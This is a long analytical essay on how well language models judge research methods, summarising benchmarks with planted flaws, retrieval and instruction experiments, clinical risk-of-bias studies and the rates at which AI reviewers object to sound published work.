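Poor weighing would produce lower scores. The flaw is the only difference between two designs compared side by side, but in a design judged on its own it is one detail among a thousand words about datasets, controls and measures. A model that rates the rest highly may take off only a point or two for the flaw, which is less than its scores might vary between attempts.

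But the scoring instructions specified that a design with data leakage or completely confounded conditions should score between 0 and 9. A model that noticed leakage and followed the instructions should have given the two designs very different scores. When it didn't, it may have given the flaw too little weight or missed it. A model scoring one design at a time again has to find the flaw, so the drop is weaker evidence about weighing than the reversals are.

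### When models know there is a flaw

Giving models hints is a better way to distinguish missing knowledge from poor weighing. The team took 896 pairs of designs on which at least one of three strong models had failed, and told models that one design in each pair contained a planted flaw. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both improved. Both improved again when the team also named the kind of flaw, such as an unfair comparison, and this added hint produced a larger gain than any other.

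A hint that names the kind of flaw, such as an unfair comparison, identifies which of the model's principles applies. The model also no longer has to weigh that flaw against others, like a vaguely described dataset. But the hint adds no information about the experiment. The model still has to find which design has the unfair comparison and where, and that requires understanding what makes a comparison unfair.

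Part of the gain may be an artefact, because the team picked pairs that models had already failed, and a second attempt at those would probably go a little better even without a hint. But this effect wouldn't explain why naming the kind of flaw helped so much more than just saying that there was one.

Models also improved when the team gave them separate critiques of both designs, sorted by severity, without revealing that anyone had planted a flaw. They also improved with more time to reason, although the gains tailed off. Reasoning for longer doesn't add to what a model has learned, so at least some of the failures at low effort can't be due to missing knowledge.

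### Reasons for choosing the flawed design

Ebadian and colleagues also read the reasoning of models that chose the flawed design and describe seven patterns. They don't say how common each one is.

One pattern of failure is to treat a conventional method as a valid one. In a comparison about visual reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to act on what it sees, a model credited the flawed design because it "explicitly aligns with common practice in visual RL" and marked down the original as less standard. It took the field's acceptance, real or assumed, as proof that the method was sound. The AI reviewer that criticised the particle physics paper made almost the opposite mistake, because it lacked knowledge of what the field accepts. Fries and Maris warn against inferring validity from convention in their discussion of what a study of two monkeys can establish.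 More information about the field's usual practice might have made the visual RL model's judgment worse.

Models also mistook detail for rigour. One noticed that the flawed design leaked some information through its captions, which could have been grounds for rejecting it. The model called the leak minor and preferred that design because the leak was disclosed, while the other design's procedure was unspecified. The model had identified the flaw, so this is a clear case of poor weighing rather than missing knowledge.

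The benchmark may exaggerate how much harm rewarding detail does. The original proposals omit whatever the paper didn't report, while an edit can fill such a gap with a precise but harmful detail. A model that rewards detail will then tend to prefer the flawed version. In ordinary papers, a detailed account of the method is often a sign of care, and a reviewer would usually be right to give it some credit.

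Other models repeated the justification given for the flawed design. If the edit includes a claim that a restriction makes the comparison fair, the model may cite fairness as a reason to prefer the flawed design. A human reviewer in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

Some models argued both for and against the same design choice. For example, one flawed design left certain failures out of a method's win rate. A model wrote that leaving them out "raises a red flag" when the original design came first, but that it dealt with the issue "perfectly" when the original came second.

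In another pattern, the model criticises both designs but never decides which problem is worse. The remaining two patterns look more like failures of knowledge. In one, some models claimed to remember the published paper but misquoted it. In the other, some applied a real principle in the wrong situation or in the wrong direction.

### Why alignment researchers want to know

The test grew out of work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Three of its four authors were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They expect AI to do more and more of the research that makes AI systems more capable, and they want alignment research to keep pace. One way is to automate alignment research too. But an automated researcher could run an experiment correctly and still miss that the result doesn't support its claim. Bad experiments have to be filtered out before they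 run, and if models propose thousands of experiments, a model will probably do the filtering too.

Machine-learning engineers often have a score to improve. Ebadian and colleagues argue that alignment research depends more on deciding which experiment to run and what counts as success, which makes poor judgment harder to detect.

Two of the same researchers worked on a companion test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) describes it as the first benchmark of how well models evaluate AI safety research. The benchmark has 92 pairs of research proposals that Opus 4.6 wrote and safety researchers rated. The team estimates that experienced researchers agree with the benchmark's preferences 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

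The ratings cover a proposal's overall quality and not just its soundness, so a low score doesn't mean that a model can't judge methods. But one of the errors is poor weighing. The rating instructions said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Models were given these instructions and still seemed to base many of their choices on that. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

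### Too lenient, or unable to discriminate?

If models can identify flaws but give them too little weight, telling them to be stricter ought to help. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,099 ICLR submissions whose reviewers had agreed about soundness, rating 641 as sound and 458 as weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, without the results. Twelve models then judged each plan, first with a neutral prompt and then with one that told them to assume low soundness unless the design was clearly strong.

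| | Neutral prompt: weak plans rejected | Neutral prompt: sound plans rejected | Strict prompt: weak plans rejected | Strict prompt: sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 4% | 89% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 3% | 72% | 34% |
| Average of 12 models | 26% | 8% | 80% | 64% |

With the neutral prompt, the models approved about three-quarters of the weak plans. With the strict prompt, they approved only a fifth of the weak plans but also rejected most of the sound ones. The difference between the rejection rates for weak and sound plans, which measures how well the models told them apart, fell on average from 18 points to 16. GPT-5.4 was the best at telling them apart with the neutral prompt, but it rejected every plan with the strict one.

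Opus 4.6 was an exception. Its gap grew from 25 points to 39 under the strict prompt, so leniency seems to have been part of its problem. For most of the other models, the strict prompt only lowered the number of approvals. Weighing flaws well means giving more weight to the serious ones, but an instruction to be harsh adds weight to all of them.

The models may have failed in some cases because they saw only the plans. The reviewers had read the full papers, and some weaknesses show up only in the results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without the results. Measured against their verdicts, the models still approved 65% of the unsound plans under the neutral prompt, and the strict prompt narrowed the gap from 26 points to 18.

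In a further test, the team planted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment in 100 plans that reviewers had rated as sound. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the plans before the change and 1% after it. A blatant enough flaw can therefore decide its verdict, but Ho and colleagues found it insensitive to subtler ones. The study doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 failed to detect the subtler flaws or detected them and rated them as minor. But the study's weak plans come from real research, so their flaws aren't limited to ones a model could generate. That makes the low scores harder to explain by poor weighing alone.

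### From judgment to review

In all these tests, the model is asked for a verdict on soundness, but a reviewer has to raise problems without being told to look for them. Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether automatic reviewing systems do this when a paper's results, interpretations and claims don't fit together.

Their software creates counterfactual papers, versions of a paper with faulty reasoning added. In the Parkinson's study, it might leave the monkey results unchanged but rewrite the conclusion to say that the brain rhythm causes the disease. The experiment showed only that the rhythm changed when a drug produced the symptoms, so a reviewer could identify the fault from the paper alone. If a system detects the fault, its review of the altered paper should differ from its review of a paper without the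 fault. Dycke and Gurevych tested a range of systems and found that the faults had no significant effect on the reviews.

Missing field knowledge probably doesn't explain the failure, because the test is whether a paper's claims match its own results. The systems may never have compared the two, or they may have detected the mismatch and still written the comments they write about most papers, as the models of 2024 tended to do. We can't tell which from the reviews alone. The lack of a significant effect also doesn't prove that there was no effect. If nine of a review's ten comments would be the same for either version, a real change in the tenth could be hard to detect.

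The result is also dated. The first version of the study came out in 2025, and later systems, such as the one in the AAAI pilot and GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview, have done much better on similar errors in tests that checked for the specific flaw.

Even so, a system can judge correctly but leave that judgment out of what it writes, as the AAAI system did with some significance errors. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) found a much larger gap on a related task, which asked six systems whether anyone had already studied 40 questions taken from newly accepted papers. When it had to answer yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The other five systems had gaps of 30 to 62 points.

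### Why other fields may differ

In machine learning, much of the failure is poor weighing. Models can often explain a flaw that they don't act on, and they choose better when told what to look for. This suggests that they have the knowledge to criticise methods, at least for the general principles in this benchmark.

But *Tampered ML* was unlikely to reveal missing knowledge. Opus 4.6 planned every flaw, so the benchmark contains none that Opus 4.6 couldn't think of. The checks removed flaws that a reader couldn't detect without the original paper. The team also favoured papers that a competent machine-learning researcher from another subfield could follow. The benchmark therefore mostly tests general knowledge of methods, in a field whose methods the models probably know better than those of most other fields.

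A benchmark in synthetic chemistry or field ecology, with flaws written by specialists, could turn out differently. o3 misread the acid concentrations in the materials paper that Son and colleagues used, and a hint about weighing would not have supplied the chemistry it lacked. Auditing the models' reasoning, as *Tampered ML* did, would be a good way to tell the two problems apart in such a field. Models that named the right detail but gave the wrong reason would be missing knowledge, while models that gave the right reason when the designs were shown in one order, but chose the flawed design when the order was reversed, would again be weighing poorly.

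The distinction is also less clear outside machine learning, because deciding how much a flaw matters can take field knowledge. Kim and colleagues found AI criticisms that were accurate by a general standard but too severe for the subfield. A model can flag that small samples are risky and that the Parkinson's study used only two monkeys. Judging whether that is a fatal flaw requires knowing what a second monkey is for in this kind of experiment and what the team can claim without a third.

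## Does supplying field knowledge improve the criticism?

If models write weak criticisms because they lack field knowledge, supplying that knowledge should help. Researchers have tried fetching relevant papers for a model, giving it detailed instructions, training it on past reviews, and providing criteria that specialists wrote. The results differ, partly because only some of these methods supply field knowledge.

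### Reading the cited papers

A reviewer can catch the misreported trial in the invented Parkinson's study only by knowing that trial or reading it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* offers a way to compare knowing a source with reading it. Its team took 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July. All 30 were too recent to be in the models' training data. Language models then planted four types of error in the preprints: misreported citations, inconsistent numbers, wrong mathematics and general problems, such as an abstract that contradicts the paper.

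Each type of error had a subtle, a clear and a blatant version. One subtle citation error changed a percentage from 14.3 to 16.5, and one blatant error turned an upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons into a lower limit. The team spread each paper's 12 errors over three copies and kept a fourth copy unaltered to count false alarms. One paper had too few equations to alter, so the total was 357 errors.

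Twelve systems reviewed the papers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed them twice, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with almost 6,000 words of instructions. Claude Code, an agent running Opus 4.7, could also run programs and download papers. Skepthical, the team's own system, combines models from three companies and always downloads cited papers to check what the manuscript says about them. Three models voted on whether each review had found each error. A team member checked the votes for one paper and agreed with 127 of the 132.

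These are the shares of citation errors that the main systems found, out of 45 in each field:

| System | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 21% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 11% | 27% |
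| Claude Code, long instructions | 27% | 60% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 53% |

With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 found 18% of the errors in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning. It had no search tool, so it had to rely on what it had learned about the cited work in training. Skepthical, which had access to that work, did about equally well in both fields.

The team offers two explanations for the difference between fields. One is that machine learning had more errors that anyone familiar with the field could catch, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper (14, compared with four in astrophysics). The other is that the models know the machine-learning literature better. Taken together, the three models with long instructions found 17% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. If the machine-learning errors had contained the same mix as the astrophysics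 ones, the models would still have found 40%. The mix accounts for about a quarter of the difference, although this estimate relies on Claude's sorting of the errors in a single pass.

Other differences between the two sets may have contributed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the machine-learning ones, and Tu and colleagues found that detection rates depend heavily on which model wrote the errors. The machine-learning papers were also shorter. GPT-5.5 did 12 to 16 points better on the machine-learning papers for the other three types of error, so that set was probably easier in general. But it did 40 points better on citations, which is hard to explain without a difference in knowledge.

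So models do miss errors because they don't know a field's literature, but knowing it isn't enough. Even in machine learning, GPT-5.5 found only 29% of the citation errors with the one-sentence request, and Opus 4.7 found 13%. The long instructions made the models check citations against what they already knew. The instructions couldn't have taught them the literature, because they contain nothing specific to any field. In astrophysics the same instructions helped much less, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with them, presumably because it had less to check the citations against.

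Giving a model access to the papers wasn't enough either. Claude Code could have downloaded them, but according to its logs, it never did in the astrophysics runs.

Skepthical found 21 of the 45 citation errors in astrophysics (47%), but only some of those detections came from reading the cited papers. Claude traced 11 of them to the stage that reads cited papers, and the other ten appeared elsewhere in the reviews. Those ten alone would give a detection rate of 22%, about what other systems achieved without opening a cited paper, so retrieval may have roughly doubled the rate. Most of the errors that the retrieval stage missed were in claims it never selected for checking. It starts with one claim per 10,000 characters, up to ten, and then adds at most three that look suspicious.

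These results concern a paper's discussion of other papers, which is only a small part of judging its methods. The team left out missing controls and inadequate experiments because such flaws are harder to quantify and often have no clear right answer. The results therefore don't show whether reading the literature would help a model detect when an experiment can't support its conclusion.

### Reading similar papers

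Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, tested retrieval on flaws that are closer to that. Their benchmark, LimitGen, starts from 500 NLP papers released in spring 2024. Human experts decided which flaws would suit each paper, GPT-4o rewrote the relevant passages, and the experts checked the results. This produced 1,000 examples, covering 11 kinds of limitation:

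- methodology: poor data quality, or an unsuitable method
- experimental design: too few competing methods, too few datasets, unsuitable datasets, or no ablation study (a test that removes one component to see what it contributes)
- analysis of results: too little analysis, or too few measures of performance
- literature review: gaps in coverage, irrelevant citations, or wrong descriptions of earlier work.

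Many of the alterations are deletions. For example, GPT-4o removed the comparisons to create a paper with too few competing methods. The model under test was told which of the four areas to look at and could name three limitations.

In the retrieval condition, the system used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to find related work. It chose the five most similar papers and gave the model extracts on the area in question. Human graders then judged 100 examples. These are GPT-4o's results:

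| Area of the flaw | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with similar papers |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | 36% | 48% |
| Experimental design | 56% | 78% |
| Analysis of results | 67% | 79% |
| Literature review | 25% | 43% |
| Average | 46% | 62% |

Retrieval helped most with experimental design. It supplies field norms fairly directly, since a model can see from similar papers which datasets and competing methods researchers in the area normally use, and notice when one is missing. Retrieval might also help with the deleted passages that every system missed in Litvak's psychology papers.

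Supplying similar papers helped less with unsuitable methods, the kind of flaw that bears most directly on whether a study can support its claim. GPT-4o found four of the 12 such flaws without the similar papers and five with them. Xu and colleagues suggest that recognising an unsuitable method takes a deeper understanding of the paper's argument. One more flaw found out of 12 is too small a difference to show any effect, but we would expect this result if similar papers give examples of normal practice without explaining when that practice is wrong.

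LimitGen also comes close to the experiment that the studies of vague criticism lacked, in which only the supplied knowledge changes. Xu and colleagues had people rate GPT-4o-mini's criticisms of ICLR 2025 submissions from 1 to 5. One of the ratings, soundness, measures how specific, practical and coherent a criticism is. GPT-4o-mini's average soundness was 2.78 without retrieval. Adding the five most relevant of 18 retrieved papers raised it by 0.77 points, while adding the five least relevant raised it by 0.09. Both retrieval conditions had a longer prompt and an instruction to use other papers, so these can't explain the difference between them.

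This is good evidence that some vague criticism comes from missing knowledge. GPT-4o gained even more, rising from 2.84 to 3.97. Its criticisms' overlap with those of the human reviewers rose only from 16% to 19%, but human reviewers' criticisms overlap so little with one another that a large increase was unlikely.

How much a system gained from the retrieved papers depended on how well it could use them. The share of planted flaws that GPT-4o found rose by 16 points, while two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, each gained four or five. GPT-4o-mini gained six points alone and 18 in MARG, a system in which several copies of the model discuss a paper and refine one another's comments. Organising the work this way therefore seems to have tripled the benefit of retrieval.

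Some of these gains may be overestimated. The search could have returned a later paper that describes the original study, which would reveal what GPT-4o had removed. The models also date from 2024. Newer models have learned more of the literature and may gain less from being given it, as GPT-5.5's results on machine-learning citations suggest.

Evidence from fields outside AI is limited. Specialists in biomedicine and computer networks altered five papers each, giving 16 examples per field. With retrieval, GPT-4o succeeded on eight biomedicine examples, up from five, and on nine network examples, up from six. These gains are in the same direction as the main results, but three extra successes per field are too few to show whether retrieval matters more in fields that models know less well.

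### Longer instructions and better tools

A specialist could write a field's norms into a model's instructions, for example by explaining why neurophysiologists accept studies with two monkeys. The long instructions in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* instead tell the reviewer to compare the methods with the results, look for overstated claims, and check that every result mentioned in the text appears in the paper. A model that does better with these instructions is being more thorough, since they add no field knowledge.

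The team also wrote a 471-word version that names the four types of error and gives a brief example of each. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of all planted errors the system found. The second is its false-positive rate, the share of its objections to unaltered papers that the judges considered clearly false.

| System and field | 27 words | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|
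| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 61% / 9% | 69% / 17% | 61% / 3% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 64% / 9% | 76% / 21% | 81% / 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics | 37% / 1% | 53% / 19% | 53% / 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, machine learning | 44% / 6% | 66% / 11% | 72% / 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, astrophysics | 12% / 7% | 21% / 27% | 37% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, machine learning | 11% / 4% | 49% / 21% | 51% / 23% |
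| Claude Code, astrophysics | 29% / 7% | 53% / 17% | 61% / 4% |
| Claude Code, machine learning | 34% / 7% | 67% / 12% | 73% / 7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did worst of the three models when given a one-sentence request, gained the most from the long instructions, improving by 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning. GPT-5.5 gained 17 points in machine learning and almost nothing in astrophysics. Most of the improvement usually came from the short version of the instructions, much as naming the kind of flaw helped models in *Tampered ML*. In astrophysics, the extra 5,000 words in the long version helped mainly by reducing false objections.

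Tools helped where a program could check the answer. With the long instructions, Claude Code's detection rate in astrophysics was 12 percentage points higher than that of a single Opus 4.7 call for numerical errors, and 16 points higher for mathematical errors. Claude Code wrote and ran 21 Python scripts across the astrophysics papers. In machine learning, where there was less to calculate, tools made no significant difference.

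When given the one-sentence request, Claude Code wrote no scripts and did worse than a single call to the same model. It could have checked the numbers but didn't, and it didn't read the cited papers either.

The low false-positive rates are encouraging, but they depend on how the team counted. GPT-4.1 first selected the objections that were definite enough to check, excluding those open to interpretation. For general objections, the category closest to methodological criticism, three model judges decided which were false, and their verdicts agreed only weakly to moderately. They rejected 3% of these objections from the leading systems. This rate doesn't measure whether a specialist would think the remaining objections worth making.

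Objections to mathematics were far less reliable. The checks rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, and these rejected objections made up half of all false positives. Skepthical's overall rejection rates were 3% and 4%, but the team checked mathematical objections with Skepthical's own mathematics module, which may have made its results look better.

### Training on past reviews

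Reviews reflect much of a field's unwritten knowledge, including which shortcuts reviewers forgive, and a model trained on enough of them might pick some of this up. OpenReviewer-8B is an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, further trained on about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested it alongside a 14-billion-parameter reviewer from Tu and colleagues, also tuned for machine-learning papers.

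OpenReviewer-8B found three of the 180 machine-learning errors and the other system found five. Both rates are under 3%, even though the systems were trained for machine learning. They did no better in astrophysics, and they had the highest false-positive rates of any system in either field.

This doesn't show that training on reviews is useless. Both models are small, and the team compared them with some of the largest available. Without the training, the small models might have found even fewer errors, but the team didn't test this. A fair test would compare one model before and after training, or train a leading model on the same reviews.

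The task may also have been a poor fit for OpenReviewer-8B. Conference reviewers seldom report a changed digit or a misquoted percentage, so a model that imitates them probably won't report many either. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the model learned what specialists consider normal. A better test would give it something like the two-monkey study and check whether it raises an objection.

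### Criteria for clinical trials

Medical researchers have written more detailed guidance on how to judge a study than researchers in most fields. The RoB 2 tool from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, assesses the risk of bias in a randomised trial. It covers five domains: how the trial assigned people to treatments, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting of results. A reviewer answers short "signalling questions" in each domain, and an algorithm turns the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

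Some of these questions can be answered from what the paper reports, and others call for judgement. Suppose 200 people with Parkinson's receive either a drug or a placebo, and 30 leave before the end. One RoB 2 question is whether the trial has outcome data for nearly everyone, which a reviewer can answer from those two numbers. Another is whether someone's data could be missing because of how they were doing. If people who got worse on the drug tended to leave, the drug would look better than it is. To answer this second question, a reviewer needs some knowledge of why people with Parkinson's drop out of trials.

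Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet apply RoB 2 to 40 trials. On average, Claude matched the answers three trained reviewers had agreed on through discussion for 83% of the signalling questions. Excluding two questions whose answers varied too little, it did worst on whether the outcome could have affected which data were missing and whether it probably had.

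Poor reading caused part of this apparent failure of judgement. Claude sometimes miscounted how many people had joined and finished a trial, and the mistake carried over into its answers about missing data. In another case, it quoted the paper's description of how a psychologist had made the randomisation list with Excel's random-number function, then answered that the paper gave no information about how the list was made.

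Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, tested OpenAI's o3 on 50 trials. They compared o3's ratings with their own panel's, and the panel's ratings with those in the published reviews that the trials came from. The last two columns of this table give Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

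| Domain | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reviewers: same rating (Huang and colleagues) | o3 and panel: kappa (Gandhi and colleagues) | Published reviews and panel: kappa (Gandhi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 85% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Departures from intended treatment | 65% or 55% | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Missing data | 84% | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 76% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Selective reporting | 94% | 0.37 | 0.22 |
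| Overall | 65% or 70% | 0.23 | 0.36 |

(Claude has two figures in some rows because RoB 2 has separate questions for the effect of being assigned a treatment and the effect of actually following it.)

Both models did worst on departures from the intended treatment. To rate this domain, a reviewer may have to decide whether an extra drug or a missed session would have changed the result, which can depend on the disease. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that human reviewers disagree here partly because they lack expertise in the subject. Models do better on randomisation, where a reviewer can usually check whether the paper describes a proper procedure.

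The pattern is consistent with models knowing general methods but not enough about particular fields. It isn't conclusive, because the domains don't cleanly separate reporting from judgement, and people also disagreed most in some of the domains that require judgement. o3 agreed with the panel slightly more than the published reviews did on missing data, measurement and selective reporting, but with 50 trials those differences could be due to chance.

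A third study, *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, de Souza and colleagues, 2026), separates the two steps more clearly. It used a newer tool, ROBUST-RCT, which has six items, each with two steps, and the second step is the judgement of risk. On those judgements, four models had agreement scores of 0.46 to 0.69 with a group of medical students. The measure, Gwet's AC2, counts near misses as partial agreement, so the scores aren't comparable with the kappas above. The study covered only nine trials, too few to tell whether the models did better on the first steps than on the second.

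Models can match individual people when the task is only to say what a paper reports. In *Set-up, validation, evaluation, and cost-benefit analysis of an AI-assisted assessment*, Kniffert, Kathoefer and colleagues had models check life-science papers for responsible research practices, such as reporting randomisation, blinding and sample sizes. According to a review of the study on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, the best model was right about 90% of the time and a single human reviewer about 86%. The review also notes that these figures may include papers the team had used to improve its prompts, and that models tended to report a practice as followed when the paper didn't mention it. That error is serious because the checklist is meant to find omissions, and it resembles the models' failure to notice deleted passages in other tests.

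### Right answers, wrong rating

Claude sometimes answered the signalling questions well but then gave the wrong rating, apparently because it weighed its answers poorly. When Huang and colleagues ignored its ratings and fed its answers into RoB 2's algorithm, agreement with the reviewers on departures from intended treatment rose from 55% to 95% in the trials assessed for the effect of following the treatment.

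But the reviewers had rated 19 of those 20 trials as high risk in that domain, so a program that always answered "high risk" would also have scored 95%. On the overall rating for the same trials, the algorithm raised Claude's agreement from 70% to 90%, but always answering "high risk" would have scored 100%. The algorithm did correct Claude's inconsistencies, but these trials can't show that it helps a model tell good trials from bad ones. In the other 20 trials, whose ratings varied more, the algorithm raised agreement on departures from treatment only from 65% to 67.5%.

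Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, compared RoB 2 with its predecessor, RoB 1, using 100 trials for each. Four models had kappas of 0.27 to 0.39 with published ratings on RoB 1, but only 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2. Nyrhi and colleagues say that trained people typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20 on RoB 2, so the models' low scores reflect the criteria as much as the models.

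Some of the disagreement came from missing documents. To judge selective reporting, a reviewer needs the trial's protocol, which states in advance what the team planned to measure. The models often couldn't get it, even after finding the registration number, and marked the trial down. Wherever the protocol was unavailable, Nyrhi and colleagues substituted the published human rating for selective reporting. This left o3's agreement on the overall rating at about 0.05. They conclude that the models were mainly too strict in how they weighed the evidence, which more documents wouldn't fix.

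All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Even *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026), published in September 2026, describes work done between December 2024 and February 2025. Current models would probably read the trials more accurately, but it is less clear that they would agree more with experts who disagree among themselves.

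The risk-of-bias studies also gave every model the criteria, so they can't show how much the criteria helped. To measure that, researchers would need to have the same model judge the same trials with and without the criteria.

Written criteria also leave out some field knowledge. Huang and colleagues found that Cochrane's reviewers sometimes accepted that a trial had concealed its assignments properly even though the paper didn't say so. In one case they reasoned that the trial was "conducted by an experienced investigator and clinical trial network" and that the paper had probably omitted the details to save space. The study's own reviewers went by the text and were stricter. The Cochrane reviewers used the same sort of knowledge as the physicist who knew that CERN keeps its analysis details internally. They may have been right about that trial, but a model can't learn from RoB 2 which investigators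 have earned such trust.

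## Do models object to sound work, and do they agree with themselves?

A detection rate means little until we know how often the same model objects to sound work, because a reviewer that objected to every sentence of a paper would find most planted flaws. Litvak, for example, didn't check how many of GPT-5.5's 512 comments on the psychology papers were false.

### Two hundred published articles

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four current models, two proprietary and two open-weight, review 200 articles that had already passed peer review. The articles appeared in 2026 in 20 journals of general science, life science and clinical medicine, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Each model reviewed every article under a blinded protocol. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection.

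That average doesn't describe any of the four models well, because three objected to nearly everything and one let most of it through. The harshest sent back all 200 articles, the next two sent back an average of 185 (92.5%), and the most lenient sent back 35 (17.5%). The harshest and the most lenient gave opposite verdicts on 165 articles, so at least one of them was wrong about each of those.

Hamroun also planted one field-specific flaw in the methods or statistics of each article. The models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws. In the invented Parkinson's study, such a flaw might be recording patients soon after they take their medication, which can weaken the brain rhythms linked to the disease. A reviewer with general knowledge of methods might ask about medication, but would need some knowledge of neurology to judge how much it matters.

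The best detection rate is lower than the 71% that GPT-5.5 reached on Litvak's psychology papers. Field-specific flaws may be harder for models to find, which would be expected if models know general method but not field norms. But the two studies used different models and planted their errors differently, so the gap is weak evidence.

### Is it wrong to send back a published article?

Hamroun concludes that the models have low specificity, meaning they fail to pass sound papers. This assumes the articles are sound, but journals do publish flawed work, including the hundreds of papers with leakage. Still, if "major revision" meant "unsound", the verdicts of three models would imply that more than nine in ten articles in leading journals are unsound, which is hard to believe.

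A recommendation of major revision usually doesn't mean that a study is unsound. A reviewer may ask for major revision because a sound study needs another analysis or a narrower claim. It is also a normal response to a first submission. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), a simulation of academic publishing, assumes that editors accept 1% of reviewed papers in the first round, ask for major revision of 48% and reject 51%, though these figures aren't meant to match real practice closely. A model that treats a manuscript as a first submission might well recommend major revision by default, even though these articles had already been through review.

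The split verdicts at NeurIPS suggest that human reviewers wouldn't pass all of them either. Guo (2026) reports in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* that 76% of the 125,031 initial reviews for ICLR 2027 gave one of the two lower ratings on a four-point scale. Hamroun's models sent articles back at a similar rate, but ICLR's reviewers were reading new submissions, most of which the conference rejects.

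The instructions may also make models harsher. Guo's prompt included a sentence telling models that most submissions are not accepted and that they should neither inflate nor deflate their scores. Without that sentence, the share of papers rated acceptable rose by 8 to 21 percentage points across four models. But the prompt can't easily explain why Hamroun's models differed so much from one another, since they all worked under the same protocol.

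Models can also be lenient. *All accept no reject* (2026) found a "yes-bias" in the models it tested as reviewers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), several models rated the same 150 ICLR submissions. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 96% of them weak accept or higher, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for only 7%. Each model seems to have its own threshold for accepting a paper, which needn't reflect its knowledge of the field.

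Award-winning papers are a somewhat better test than ordinary published ones. Guo collected papers that had won awards at conferences in 2025 and 2026 and excluded those that a model recognised. GPT-6 Astra gave one of the two lower ratings to 18 of 20 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol to 16 of 20 and Claude Fable 5.2 to five of ten. Asked where the papers ranked among all submissions, the two GPT models placed the award winners within one percentile of an ordinary sample. Strictness alone doesn't explain these similar rankings, since a model that was strict with every paper could still have ranked the winners higher. Committees also give awards for originality and importance, though, so this isn't a pure test of how well models judge methods.

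### What would count as a false alarm

To establish a false alarm, researchers have to check the criticism as well as the verdict. The criticism must make a definite claim about the study, and a specialist with the supplementary files must find that the claim is untrue or doesn't weaken the conclusion. Whether "only two monkeys" weakens the conclusion depends on how much the authors claim.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) comes close to such a check. Three open-weight models read articles from eight MDPI journals and answered whether each contained "clear errors". All three said that most did. Gemma 3 27B reported clear errors in almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B reported them in over 90% of articles in six of the journals. A check of 30 articles found two plausible errors, both too complex to confirm. If those 30 are typical, more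 than nine in ten of the reports were false, though with so small a sample, up to about 22% could be correct.

Those models are weak by current standards, and newer ones make far fewer false claims. Guo had GPT-6.1 Sol check the weaknesses that two versions of Claude Opus had listed for 30 papers. It found that the papers' text supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and contradicted 5%. For the older Opus 4.6, the figures were 87% and 8%. Experts who rated AI criticisms for Kim and colleagues also judged most of them correct, and the leading systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* had fairly low false-positive rates. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) found AI reviews of 20 computer architecture submissions more severe than the human ones, but suggests that many of the AI reviews' extra comments may be valid concerns that the human reviewers hadn't recorded.

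Guo's check, like King and Worthington's, can't show whether an accurate criticism matters.

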